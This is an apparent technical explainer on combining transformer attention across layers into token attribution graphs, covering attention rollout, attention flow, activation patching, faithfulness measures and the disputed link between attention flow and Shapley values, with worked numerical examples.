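# Combining token-to-token attributions across transformer layers into information-flow graphs

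## How tokens exchange information inside a transformer

A transformer is the type of neural network used in almost all large language models. It processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets the representation of one token take in information from others. After the last layer, the prediction of the next word may depend on any part of the input, and the output alone is not enough to determine which part. Token-to-token attribution methods try to determine this by assigning a number to the information transferred between each pair of tokens in each layer. They then join the layers into one graph and use it to compute how much each input token contributed to the output.

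Most of these methods need only one forward pass (one run of the model on the text), plus some arithmetic on the values it produces. The alternative is to alter the input or the model's internals and rerun the model for each alteration. *RIFT* (Jin, Dong and Li, 2026) gives auditing as one use for a method that needs little compute. When a model answers a question from retrieved documents, an auditor can check which of the retrieved facts the model used in its reply.

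Much of the testing in this field uses one kind of sentence. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a twelve-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). A simple solution is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences.

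### The residual stream and the blocks that write to it

The model first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. Every position in the sequence then carries a running vector, the residual stream. Each layer has an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, and each block computes its output from the stream and adds it back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. A block can remove what an earlier block added only by adding a vector that cancels it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some attention heads and neurons do this.

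After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by an unembedding matrix. This gives a logit, or score, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each by the total. Because the final vector is a sum, the logit for "Mary" is also a sum if we treat the last normalisation step as a fixed rescaling. It has one term for the embedding and one for each block that added to the stream.

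Attention is the only operation that moves information from one position to another. An attention block contains several heads working in parallel, twelve per layer in GPT-2 small. For each position $i$, a head compares a query vector at $i$ with a key vector at every position $j$ open to it, and a softmax turns the comparisons into attention weights $A_{ij}$. In the matrix of weights, row $i$ belongs to the position that reads and column $j$ to the position it reads from. Every row sums to one. Columns have no such constraint, since many positions can read the same token heavily. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the vector that a head adds to the stream at position $i$ as

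$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV},$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$ and $W_{OV}$, the OV map, is the product of the head's value and output matrices. The attention weight settles how strongly position $i$ reads position $j$, and the OV map settles which vector arrives. A heavy weight can therefore go with a small transfer. Suppose $x_j W_{OV}$ has length 0.1 for a comma and length 5 for a name. A weight of 0.9 on the comma then delivers a vector of length 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on the name delivers one of length 0.5.

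The MLP block works on each position separately, so it can transform what attention has gathered there but cannot move information between positions. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, applies a non-linear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Before each block, modern transformers apply layer normalisation (LayerNorm), which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Llama 2 and other recent models use a variant, RMSNorm, that skips the mean subtraction.

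Softmax and LayerNorm are nonlinear, which makes it hard to split a result cleanly among the tokens that went into it. The usual workaround is frozen attention, which treats the attention weights from one forward pass as constants. If the divisor in LayerNorm is also held constant, what position $j$ sends to position $i$ is a fixed linear function of $x_j$. However, the calculation then leaves out why a head attended to position $j$, which another token may have determined. This omission matters for the IOI sentence, because Wang and colleagues found a group of heads that steer later heads' attention away from "John".

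In an encoder such as BERT, every position can attend to every other, and classifiers usually take their input from CLS, an extra token added to the text for that purpose. In a decoder such as GPT-2 or Llama, a causal mask sets all attention weights on later positions to zero. The first token can attend only to itself, so its row in every attention matrix is a 1 followed by zeros, while the fifth token spreads its weight over five positions. Today's chatbots are decoders, but Abnar and Zuidema (2020) worked with encoders in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, which introduced two of the oldest methods in this field. The difference matters because a causal mask gives the first tokens of a prompt far more routes to the output than the last ones.

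### Why one layer's attention misleads

An attention weight identifies a position, and in later layers that position can hold information from several tokens, so an attention matrix does not directly show which words mattered. In the IOI sentence, for example, some heads in GPT-2 small attend from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first "John". Heads in an earlier layer have already copied information about the first "John" into the residual stream at "went". The later heads therefore give the second "John" a signal that the name has occurred before, rather than information about the verb.

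Abnar and Zuidema measured the problem in a six-layer encoder trained to predict whether a missing verb is singular or plural, as in "the key to the cabinets". The model reached 96% accuracy. To measure each token's importance, they replaced it with an unknown-word symbol and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. They then compared these effects with the attention weights of the CLS token by Spearman rank correlation, which depends only on how the two scores rank the tokens. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With four tokens, swapping the top two gives 0.8.

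In the first layer, where attention still acts on the input tokens, the average correlation over 2,000 sentences was 0.69. It was 0.10, −0.11 and −0.09 in layers two to four, and rose only to 0.29 in the last layer. The sharp drop after the first layer is what mixing would produce, although the correlation varied widely between sentences and the model was tiny.

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) used two methods to measure how much of a token remains at its own position after several layers, and the results seem to conflict. They ran 408 sentences through BERT and trained a linear map to recover each input token from the vector at its position. A guess counted as correct if the nearest match among the sentence's own input tokens was the right one. At the last layer, the map recovered 93% of tokens. They also measured how sensitive each vector was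 to small changes in each input embedding, and converted the sensitivities into shares that sum to one. The median share for a position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth. In the last two layers, some other token had the largest share at 30% of positions.

The two findings are compatible because a vector with hundreds of entries can hold a small but recoverable amount of information about its original token alongside much other information. The recovery test was also lenient, since the map only had to pick the right token from a sentence of 26 to 92 tokens.

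Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved a stronger result for standard decoders in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. They showed that two different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last position. The exceptions are parameter settings that random initialisation and ordinary training have zero probability of reaching. They also rebuilt 100 prompts of twenty tokens each, without error, from GPT-2 small's vectors at all positions in one layer. In principle, then, every token can be recovered from the final vector, but this is useless for attribution because a recoverable token may have almost no influence on the prediction. A useful score has to measure how much a token changed the result.

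### The layered graph and the choices behind every method

The layered graph represents mixing across the whole network, with one node for each token in each layer. Jin and colleagues write $(\ell, i)$ for token $i$ after layer $\ell$, with $\ell = 0$ for the input embeddings. An edge joins $(\ell, i)$ to every node $(\ell-1, j)$ that the model used to compute it. These include its own predecessor $(\ell-1, i)$, because the residual stream carries the old vector forward. In a decoder, $j$ runs only up to $i$.

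The IOI sentence above has 14 tokens, so its graph in GPT-2 small has 182 nodes and 1,260 edges. About 1.35 million routes lead from "Mary" at the bottom to the final "to" at the top. Some methods use a finer graph. *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024), for example, places one node after the attention block and another after the MLP, so the MLP's update has its own edge.

Building a method from this graph requires deciding how to weight each edge, how to combine the edges, and what to explain.

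The easiest edge weight to compute is the attention weight, averaged over the heads of a layer and adjusted for the residual connection. The alternative is a contribution, a number computed from the vector that position $j$ sends through the OV map. One argument for contributions comes from Brunner and colleagues, who proved that when a sequence is longer than the dimension of a head (64 in BERT), infinitely many sets of attention weights give exactly the same output, so some of the attention weight in a long text may have no effect.

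The rule for combining edges matters just as much. For example, two routes might lead from "Mary" to the output of a two-layer model, one with edge weights of 0.8 and then 0.3, the other with 0.2 and then 0.6. Attention rollout treats each weight as the share of a vector that passes along the edge, so it multiplies the weights along each route and adds the products, which gives 0.24 + 0.12 = 0.36. Attention flow treats each weight as an upper limit on what can pass, so each route carries only as much as its smallest weight allows, and the total is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. On the same graph, a method that keeps only the best route returns 0.24 if it multiplies the weights and 0.3 if it takes the smallest one.

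The target, which is the quantity a method explains, can be the whole vector at a position, the logit of one token, or the component of the vector along a direction that represents a concept. Suppose a head copies "John" into the last position of the IOI sentence. A method that explains the whole vector there will give the head a high score, because the head contributed a good deal to it. If the target is instead the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", the same head counts against the prediction.

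### Checking the answer by intervention

The direct way to check a score from the graph is to change something and run the model again. The simplest version replaces input tokens, as Abnar and Zuidema did. Activation patching, described in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), makes the change inside the network. Researchers save the model's activations on one prompt, then run it on a second prompt while overwriting chosen activations with the saved ones, and record how the output changes. Copying activations from an altered prompt into the original shows which ones the behaviour needs, while copying in the other direction shows which ones are enough to restore it. The two results can disagree. For example, GPT-2 small has backup heads that take over on the IOI task when the usual ones fail, so disabling a head can understate its importance.

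The altered prompt, called the counterfactual input, determines what the experiment can detect. Wang and colleagues replaced the names in the IOI sentence with three unrelated ones. This removes the repetition needed to solve the task but keeps the grammar, so patching finds the heads that respond to the repetition, not those that any English sentence would need. Because the results depend on this choice, *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods that includes IOI among its four tasks, fixes the counterfactual inputs for every example in advance.

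A circuit is a subgraph of the model's components and connections that carries out a task. Its nodes are usually attention heads and MLP blocks. A circuit describes how the model handles a family of prompts, whereas a layered graph describes how information flows between tokens in a single prompt. Wang and colleagues' circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads.

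Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model does when inputs or components change. For a circuit $C$ in a model $N$, Mueller and colleagues define it as

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the logit difference between the right answer and the answer to the counterfactual input, $m(C)$ is its value when everything outside the circuit is patched, and $m(\varnothing)$ its value when everything is. If the full model has a difference of 3.5, the fully patched model 0.5 and the circuit 2.9, the faithfulness is 0.8. For token scores, researchers more often delete the top-ranked tokens and see how far the prediction falls, or compute a Spearman correlation with the effects of replacing each token. A high value is not proof of the right mechanism. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size from the same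 discovery method and found cases where faithfulness favoured the one that performed worse on held-out prompts.

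## Attention rollout: multiplying attention matrices across layers

Attention rollout is the simplest way to join the layers into one graph, and it needs only the attention weights from a single forward pass. Abnar and Zuidema average the heads in each layer, add the residual connection, and multiply the resulting matrices across layers. Row $i$ of the product gives the estimated share of each input token in the vector at position $i$.

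### From attention weights to a single matrix

The first step replaces the attention matrices of a layer's heads with their average, $W$, whose rows still sum to one. The second step brings in the residual stream. If an attention block passed on the vectors it reads without changing them, the vectors after the layer would be

$$V_{\ell+1} = V_\ell + W V_\ell = (W + I)\,V_\ell,$$

where $V_\ell$ has one row per position and $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The rows of $W + I$ sum to two, so Abnar and Zuidema halve them:

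$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I.$$

Half of each new vector now comes from the position's own old vector and half from the positions it attends to, which is an assumption and not a measurement of what the block adds. The third step multiplies the adjusted matrices, with the last layer on the left:

$$R = A^{(L)} A^{(L-1)} \cdots A^{(1)}.$$

Some later papers multiply the matrices $W + I$ without halving them. The product is then $2^L$ times as large, but the relative scores are the same.

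Suppose a two-layer decoder reads three tokens. The last position has attention weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 in the first layer, and 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second. With similar numbers for the second position, the adjusted matrices are

$$A^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 & 0 \\ 0.05 & 0.35 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

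To get the last token's rollout, we weight the rows of $A^{(1)}$ by the last row of $A^{(2)}$ and add them:

$$0.05\,(1, 0, 0) + 0.35\,(0.3, 0.7, 0) + 0.6\,(0.1, 0.3, 0.6) = (0.215,\ 0.425,\ 0.36).$$

The same numbers come from following every path through the layered graph, from the last token at the top to an input token at the bottom.

| Path (top → middle → input) | Edge weights | Product | Total for the input token |
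|---|---|---|---|
| 3 → 1 → 1 | 0.05 × 1 | 0.05 | |
| 3 → 2 → 1 | 0.35 × 0.3 | 0.105 | |
| 3 → 3 → 1 | 0.6 × 0.1 | 0.06 | token 1: 0.215 |
| 3 → 2 → 2 | 0.35 × 0.7 | 0.245 | |
| 3 → 3 → 2 | 0.6 × 0.3 | 0.18 | token 2: 0.425 |
| 3 → 3 → 3 | 0.6 × 0.6 | 0.36 | token 3: 0.36 |

Only 0.05 of the first token's 0.215 comes from the last position attending directly to position 1 in the second layer. The other 0.165 comes through positions 2 and 3, which had already attended to the first token in the first layer. The second layer's attention weights alone would not show this contribution.

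The match between the two calculations follows from the definition of a matrix product. Written out for $L$ layers, one entry of the rollout is

$$R_{ij} = \sum_{k_1, \dots, k_{L-1}} A^{(L)}_{i\,k_{L-1}}\, A^{(L-1)}_{k_{L-1}\,k_{L-2}} \cdots A^{(1)}_{k_1\,j}.$$

Each choice of the intermediate positions $k_1, \dots, k_{L-1}$ gives one path from $i$ down to $j$, and its term is the product of the path's edge weights. If the graph lacks any edge on the path, that edge's weight is zero, so the term is zero. Every row of $R$ still sums to one because it is a weighted average of rows that each sum to one.

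Matrix multiplication adds up all these paths without listing them. For the IOI sentence in GPT-2 small, eleven products of 14-by-14 matrices cover all 1.35 million paths from "Mary" to the final position. Computing the full matrix $R$ for $d$ layers and $n$ tokens takes $O(dn^3)$ operations, because a plain product of two $n$-by-$n$ matrices takes $n^3$ multiplications. Abnar and Zuidema give $O(dn^2)$, which is right if we want only one row, such as that of the CLS token. We can start from that row of the top matrix and multiply it down through the layers, with $n^2$ multiplications each. For 1,000 tokens and 12 layers, that means 11 million multiplications instead of 11 billion.

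### Why deep rollouts lose contrast

Each row of a rollout is a weighted average of the rows of the rollout one layer below. Repeated averaging brings the rows closer together, a process called contraction. For example, if a two-token encoder has an adjusted matrix with rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8) in every layer, the rollout has rows (0.83, 0.17) and (0.34, 0.66) after two layers, and (0.671, 0.329) and (0.657, 0.343) after twelve. By then, both rows give the first token about twice the weight of the second, so the two positions have almost the same attributions.

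The Dobrushin coefficient measures how much the rows still differ. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the entries of the two rows that differ most. It is 1 if those two rows have no overlap and 0 if all rows are identical. In the example, it falls from 0.7 after one layer to 0.014 after twelve.

In *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) computed this coefficient for transformers that predict a person's age from 72 metabolic and clinical measurements, with one token per measurement. They trained models of different depths and averaged each model's rollout over the test set. The coefficient was 0.17 with 3 layers, 0.00076 with 11 and 0.0000015 with 20. The models predicted age about equally well at every depth, explaining about 69% or 70% of the variance.

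Much of this decline comes from how rollout is built. If all positions in a layer had the same attention weights, the coefficient after $L$ layers would be exactly $2^{-L}$, because only the halved identity matrix would make the rows differ. That gives 0.125, 0.00049 and 0.00000095 for the three depths, close to what Biccari and colleagues measured. Averaging over people may also have lowered their figures.

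The row that remains can still be uneven. In the trained models, the absolute differences between the average row and a uniform one summed to between 0.13 and 0.16, compared with 0.018 in randomly initialised models. It is less clear whether this unevenness reflects the prediction. Biccari and colleagues compared the rollout ranking of the measurements with one from a gradient-based attribution method. On average, the two rankings shared at least half of their top six measurements, but the correlation over all 72 was close to zero.

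In a decoder, the causal mask fixes the first row, so the other rows drift towards giving all the weight to the first token.

An older theorem describes a similar collapse in the model's own vectors. *Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) proves that in networks with attention but no residual connections or MLPs, the vectors at all positions converge towards one common vector if the weights are not too large. This happens much faster than in a product of fixed matrices, because as the vectors become more alike, so do their queries and keys, which makes the attention rows more alike and speeds up the mixing. Each layer roughly cubes the bound on the remaining difference. Cubing a difference of 0.5 at each layer would reduce it to 0.125 and then 0.002, while halving it would reduce it only to 0.25 and then 0.125.

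Residual connections change this result because they let information bypass layers. The path that bypasses every layer preserves the differences between the embeddings, and Dong and colleagues showed that for infinitely many settings of the weights, these differences don't shrink at any depth. When they removed the residual connections from BERT and two other trained models and ran the models on 128-token excerpts from Wikipedia biographies, the vectors quickly became nearly identical.

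Rollout includes the residual connection but still contracts, because it halves the weight of each token's existing vector at every layer. After twelve layers, the path that bypasses all attention has a weight of 1/4,096. The model itself adds to the embedding without shrinking it, and its OV maps can write information from other tokens in different directions.

Dong and colleagues also tested how useful paths of different lengths are, where length is the number of attention heads on the path. They trained small six-layer networks to memorise labels, sort letters and find the convex hull of a set of points, then made predictions using paths of one length at a time. Single-head paths reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks, while long paths did little better than guessing. A six-layer rollout gives only 9% of its weight to paths with one attention step and 78% to paths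 with two to four.

A collapsed rollout is therefore weak evidence that the model's token representations have become alike. Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, gives a two-token case in which each token attends only to the other. Adding the identity matrix to the attention matrix and halving the result makes both rows (0.5, 0.5), so the rollout no longer distinguishes the tokens after a single layer. Rola also computed the rollout of DINOv2-L, a 24-layer image model, averaged over 512 images. Its Dobrushin coefficient was 0.0022, which would make the image patches almost interchangeable. Yet the model's patch vectors work well for labelling individual pixels and estimating depth, which would be impossible if the patches had become alike.

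For classification, though, users normally read only the CLS row, which can be informative if it is uneven, even when all the other rows resemble it. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, tested rollout on ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer they had trained to classify defects on semiconductor wafers. They blanked out pixels from the highest score to the lowest and averaged the probability of the predicted class as pixels were removed, so lower is better. Rollout scored 0.211, while Grad-CAM, a gradient-based heatmap method, scored between 0.432 and 0.525 on three other networks.

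Two further results weaken the case for rollout. The order reversed when Jia and colleagues blurred the pixels instead of blanking them. RISE also reached about 0.1 on all four networks without access to the model's internals. It scores pixels by rerunning the model on thousands of randomly masked images.

### Separating heads and classes

Averaging the heads hides differences between them. Abnar and Zuidema therefore describe a rollout for a single head, which uses that head's own matrix in the layer of interest and the averaged matrices in all layers below. They average the heads in the lower layers because the model mixes the outputs of different heads after each attention block, so following one head through the whole stack makes little sense.

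Suppose the second layer of the three-token example has two heads. At the last position, their attention weights are (0, 1, 0) and (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), which average to the weights used above. Their separate rollouts are (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and (0.23, 0.35, 0.42), so the first head draws most on the second token and the second head draws most on the last. Abnar and Zuidema used only averaged heads in their experiments, so they don't report whether separate rollouts improve accuracy.

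A more serious fault is that rollout does not depend on the output being explained. If a photograph shows a dog and a cat, the map for "dog" is the same as the map for "cat". Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, raised this objection and two others. Rollout has no negative scores, so evidence against a class can look like evidence for it, and it often highlights irrelevant tokens. They replaced the adjusted attention matrix of each layer with

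$$\bar{A} = I + \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \left(\nabla A_h \odot S_h\right)^+,$$

where $H$ is the number of heads. $\nabla A_h$ contains the gradient of the chosen class's logit with respect to each attention weight, that is, how much the logit would change if that weight rose slightly. $S_h$ contains relevance scores, which come from passing the class score backwards through the network while keeping its total constant. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry, and the plus sign means setting negative values to zero. The matrices are then multiplied across layers as before.

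A later version multiplies the attention weights themselves by the gradients. *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) extended it to models that combine text and images. In the three-token example, suppose the last position's attention weights of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 have gradients of 2, −1 and 0.5. The products are 0.2, −0.7 and 0.1, and the negative one is set to zero. The second token had the largest attention weight, but it now gets no credit from the last position's attention in that layer. A different class would have different gradients and so a different map.

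Chefer, Gur and Wolf tested the 2020 method on outlining objects in images, removing image patches in order of score, and finding the passages that people had marked as the reason for a text's label. They reported a clear advantage over existing methods. The outlining and passage-finding tests measure agreement with human judgement, which a model need not share, so the patch-removal test is better evidence of faithfulness.

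Gradient-weighted rollout requires a backward pass through the model, and setting negative values to zero discards the evidence against a class. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) proposes weighting by the complete gradient, or by its absolute value, instead of keeping only the positive part. Plain rollout does not distinguish between classes, but it is still used where this does little harm. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) applies both methods to photographs that each contain one labelled object, using plain rollout to show the general pattern of attention and the gradient version to show the evidence for the predicted class.

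### Leaving out the early layers

Layer-selective rollout improves the maps without using gradients by multiplying the attention matrices of only some layers. Im, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers*, developed it for a system in which a small model on a user's device chooses which parts of an image to send to a larger model on a server. In the small model, the twelve-layer DeiT-Tiny, the attention of the class token (the equivalent of CLS) was noisy in the early layers, focused on the main object in the middle layers, and drifted towards the background in the last ones. Full rollout therefore includes the early noise, while a map from the last layer alone includes the drift.

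They therefore multiplied only layers 7 to 12. To choose the range, they had DeiT-Tiny keep the 60, 80 or 100 highest-scoring of an image's 196 patches and measured how accurately the larger model classified the image from those patches alone. Starting at layer 7 worked best. In the range of patch counts that mattered for their system, this partial rollout gave higher accuracy than full rollout, last-layer attention and the gradient-weighted method of 2021. Im and colleagues show the margins only as curves. With two larger models on the device, partial rollout again beat full rollout and last-layer attention and roughly matched the gradient-weighted method. It needs only one forward pass, which matters on a device with little memory.

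The best range has to be found for each model, since one of the larger models did best with layers 5 to 12. A shorter product also changes the meaning of the scores. A rollout that starts at layer 7 traces information back only to positions after layer 6, where each vector may already contain information from many patches. In the three-token example, dropping the first layer changes the last token's scores from (0.215, 0.425, 0.36) to (0.05, 0.35, 0.6), because the first token no longer gets credit for what it passed to the other two positions in that layer. Im and colleagues' test shows that such scores can pick out useful regions of an image, where neighbouring patches often show the same object, but not that they trace information back to the right input token. Finding the right token matters more in text, where neighbouring words can have very different roles.

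## Attention flow: maximum flow through the attention graph

Attention flow is the second method Abnar and Zuidema proposed. It uses the same layered graph and residual-adjusted weights as rollout, but treats each weight as a limit on how much flow an edge can carry. An input token's score is the maximum flow between it and the output within those limits.

### Capacities and bottlenecks

A flow network is a directed graph with a source, where the flow starts, and a sink, where it ends. Each edge $e$ has a capacity $c_e$, and a flow assigns each edge a number $f_e$ between 0 and $c_e$. At every node except the source and the sink, the flow in must equal the flow out (conservation). The value of a flow is the total that leaves the source, and a maximum flow is one with the highest possible value. The usual comparison is to water pipes, where each pipe's width is its capacity.

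In attention flow, the source is an output node, such as CLS in the last layer, and the sink is one input token. The edge capacities are the entries of the adjusted attention matrices. Information in the model moves from input to output, but reversing every edge and swapping the source and sink doesn't change the maximum flow. Attention flow requires a separate maximum-flow calculation for each input token.

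In the three-token example from the discussion of rollout, each path can carry only as much as its smallest weight.

| Path (top → middle → input) | Edge weights | Smallest weight | Maximum flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 → 1 → 1 | 0.05, 1 | 0.05 | |
| 3 → 2 → 1 | 0.35, 0.3 | 0.3 | |
| 3 → 3 → 1 | 0.6, 0.1 | 0.1 | token 1: 0.45 |
| 3 → 2 → 2 | 0.35, 0.7 | 0.35 | |
| 3 → 3 → 2 | 0.6, 0.3 | 0.3 | token 2: 0.65 |
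| 3 → 3 → 3 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6 | token 3: 0.6 |

Rollout gave these tokens 0.215, 0.425 and 0.36. Both methods rank them in the same order, but the top score is about twice the bottom one under rollout and only 1.4 times under flow. The flows add up to 1.7 because each token's flow is calculated separately, with every edge at full capacity. For example, the edge of weight 0.35 from the last position to position 2 counts towards both the first token and the second.

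Rollout also stays within the capacities, because at most one unit enters each node and each edge carries its share of that amount. A rollout is therefore one possible flow, so a token's maximum flow is at least its rollout score. Rollout fixes how each node divides what it receives, while attention flow finds the largest flow possible under any division.

With two layers, the paths to a token share no edges, so the maximum flow is the sum of each path's smallest weight. With more layers, this sum overcounts. Suppose a third layer, whose last row is (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), sits on top of the other two. The smallest weights on the six paths to the first token add up to 0.95, but the maximum flow is 0.75. One path shares the top edge of weight 0.2 with a second path and the bottom edge of weight 0.3 with a third. The second and third paths can use the full capacity of these two edges, so the first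 adds nothing to the maximum flow.

The max-flow min-cut theorem gives another way to find the maximum flow, which equals the smallest total capacity of any set of edges whose removal separates the source from the sink. The edges leaving the output node form one such set, and their weights sum to 1, so no score can exceed 1. The edges into the input token form another. In the two-layer example, the third token has only one incoming edge, and its weight of 0.6 equals the token's score.

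The ceiling of 1 explains much of the flatness. In an encoder where every position attends equally to all ten tokens, the flow from one position to any other token is 0.5 with two layers and 0.95 with three, while rollout gives 0.075 and 0.0875. Real attention is less even, but as layers add more routes, more tokens can come close to the ceiling, which makes their scores harder to distinguish.

Attention flow also takes a lot of computation. Abnar and Zuidema give its running time as $O(d^2 n^4)$ for $d$ layers and $n$ tokens. The graph has about $dn$ nodes and $dn^2$ edges, and the figure follows if one maximum flow takes time proportional to nodes times edges and we compute a flow for each token. For 12 layers and 1,000 tokens, that is 144 trillion steps, compared with 11 million for one row of a rollout. On questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, Jin and colleagues estimated about 73 seconds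 per prompt for attention flow with their solver, compared with 0.1 milliseconds for rollout. *FlowPrune* reduces the computation by using the min-cut theorem to prune the graph before calculating the flow. In *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022) suggest merging layers or grouping neighbouring tokens, at some loss of accuracy.

### The 2020 experiments

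Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on the verb-number encoder described earlier, which has eight heads per layer, using the same 2,000 sentences. They compared the scores with the effect of replacing each token, which they call blank-out, and with the input gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in a token's embedding. They also scored 100 sentences with DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, after training it to classify the sentiment of film reviews. The table gives the average Spearman correlations for the last layer.

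| Method | Verb number, blank-out | Verb number, gradients | Sentiment, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Attention rollout | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Attention flow | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

On the verb task, tracing attention back through the layers worked clearly better than using the last layer's attention alone. Flow and rollout correlated equally well with blank-out, the more direct test, but flow correlated better with gradients. Flow's correlation with blank-out also levelled off at an earlier layer. It was already 0.70 at the third layer, compared with 0.51 for rollout.

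However, in this model, the first layer's raw attention already had a correlation of 0.69 on blank-out, almost as high as either method reached after six layers. The measure is also fragile. In the first layer, rollout and flow differ from raw attention only by the residual connection, yet their correlation on blank-out was 0.32. Adding the residual connection to the CLS row raises the weight of CLS itself and leaves the order of all other tokens unchanged, so the drop seems to come from the rank of a single token.

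The sentiment results are much weaker. With 100 sentences and a standard deviation of about 0.2, the average has a standard error of about 0.02, so the lead of 0.04 to 0.05 over raw attention is small and the gap between rollout and flow is not meaningful. None of the three methods was very informative about this pretrained model's gradients. The 2020 experiments support rollout and flow for one small encoder on a simple grammatical task, but provide little support beyond that. Abnar and Zuidema warned that both methods would favour early tokens in decoders, and later tests confirmed that flow ranks tokens in decoders almost entirely by position.

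*Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation* (Tang, Rönchen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether flow could explain why a translation model sometimes leaves out a negation such as "not". It measured the flow between the decoder and the negation word in the source sentence. In translations from English to Chinese, the average flow to the last layer was 0.77 for negations that the model translated and 0.78 for those it dropped. From Chinese to English, the averages were 0.82 and 0.72. The correlation between flow and whether the model translated the negation was at most 0.15 across all the layers examined, in both directions.

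Tang and colleagues concluded that most of the information about the negation had reached the output side and that the fault therefore lay elsewhere. That may be true, but a high maximum flow shows only that the attention weights would have allowed the information to pass.

### The Shapley argument

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides a payoff among players who earned it together. A payoff function $v$ gives the amount $v(S)$ that each group $S$ of players can earn. A player's share is the increase in payoff when that player joins, averaged over all possible orders in which the players could join. The shares add up to the full payoff. Players who contribute equally to every group get equal shares, and a player who never adds anything gets zero. These properties determine the shares uniquely for a given $v$ if we also require that when two games are added, each player's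 shares add too.

These properties are attractive for an explanation, but computing Shapley values directly for $n$ tokens means evaluating $2^n$ groups. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) argued that attention flow gives Shapley values without this work. The players are the tokens of one layer, and a group's payoff is the flow that passes through its members. The maximum flow is computed once, for the whole graph. The paper argued that because tokens in the same layer have no edges between them, blocking one token removes only its own flow. The token then adds the same amount to any group it joins, and that amount is its Shapley value.

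Metzger and colleagues found that this argument is flawed because tokens in the same layer can share limited capacity later in the graph. Suppose a node attends to two tokens with a weight of 0.5 each, and a later node attends to that node with a weight of 0.5. Either token alone can send 0.5 to the later node, but together they still send only 0.5. Each token's contribution therefore depends on whether the other is already included. The Shapley value of each is 0.25, while a maximum-flow algorithm may route all 0.5 through one token and nothing through the other.

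The same thing happens in the three-token example. If a group's payoff is the maximum flow between the last position and the group's tokens, the payoffs are as follows.

| Group | {1} | {2} | {3} | {1, 2} | {1, 3} | {2, 3} | {1, 2, 3} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |

Averaging over the six orders gives Shapley values of 0.25, 0.35 and 0.40. The attention flows were 0.45, 0.65 and 0.6, so the ranking also changes, with the third token now above the second.

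Metzger and colleagues repaired the claim that attention flows are Shapley values by redefining the payoff. They compute a separate maximum flow for each token, as Abnar and Zuidema did, and define a group's payoff as the sum of its members' flows. Each flow is then a Shapley value. They call this correspondence trivial, and it is, because any list of scores, even random numbers, consists of Shapley values when a group's payoff is defined as the sum of its members' scores. The same is true of raw attention weights, which Ethayarajh and Jurafsky had argued could not be Shapley values. Their argument assumed that the attention on a missing token passes to the other tokens, whereas their proof for flow kept the flow fixed.

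A deeper problem, which a sound proof would not fix, is that the payoff is an amount of flow rather than anything the model outputs. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that their result holds only for this payoff, which they say reflects the model's confidence but not whether it is right. Even the link to confidence is doubtful, because every row of the adjusted matrices sums to 1. The total flow from a single output position is therefore always 1, whether the prediction is confident or a guess.

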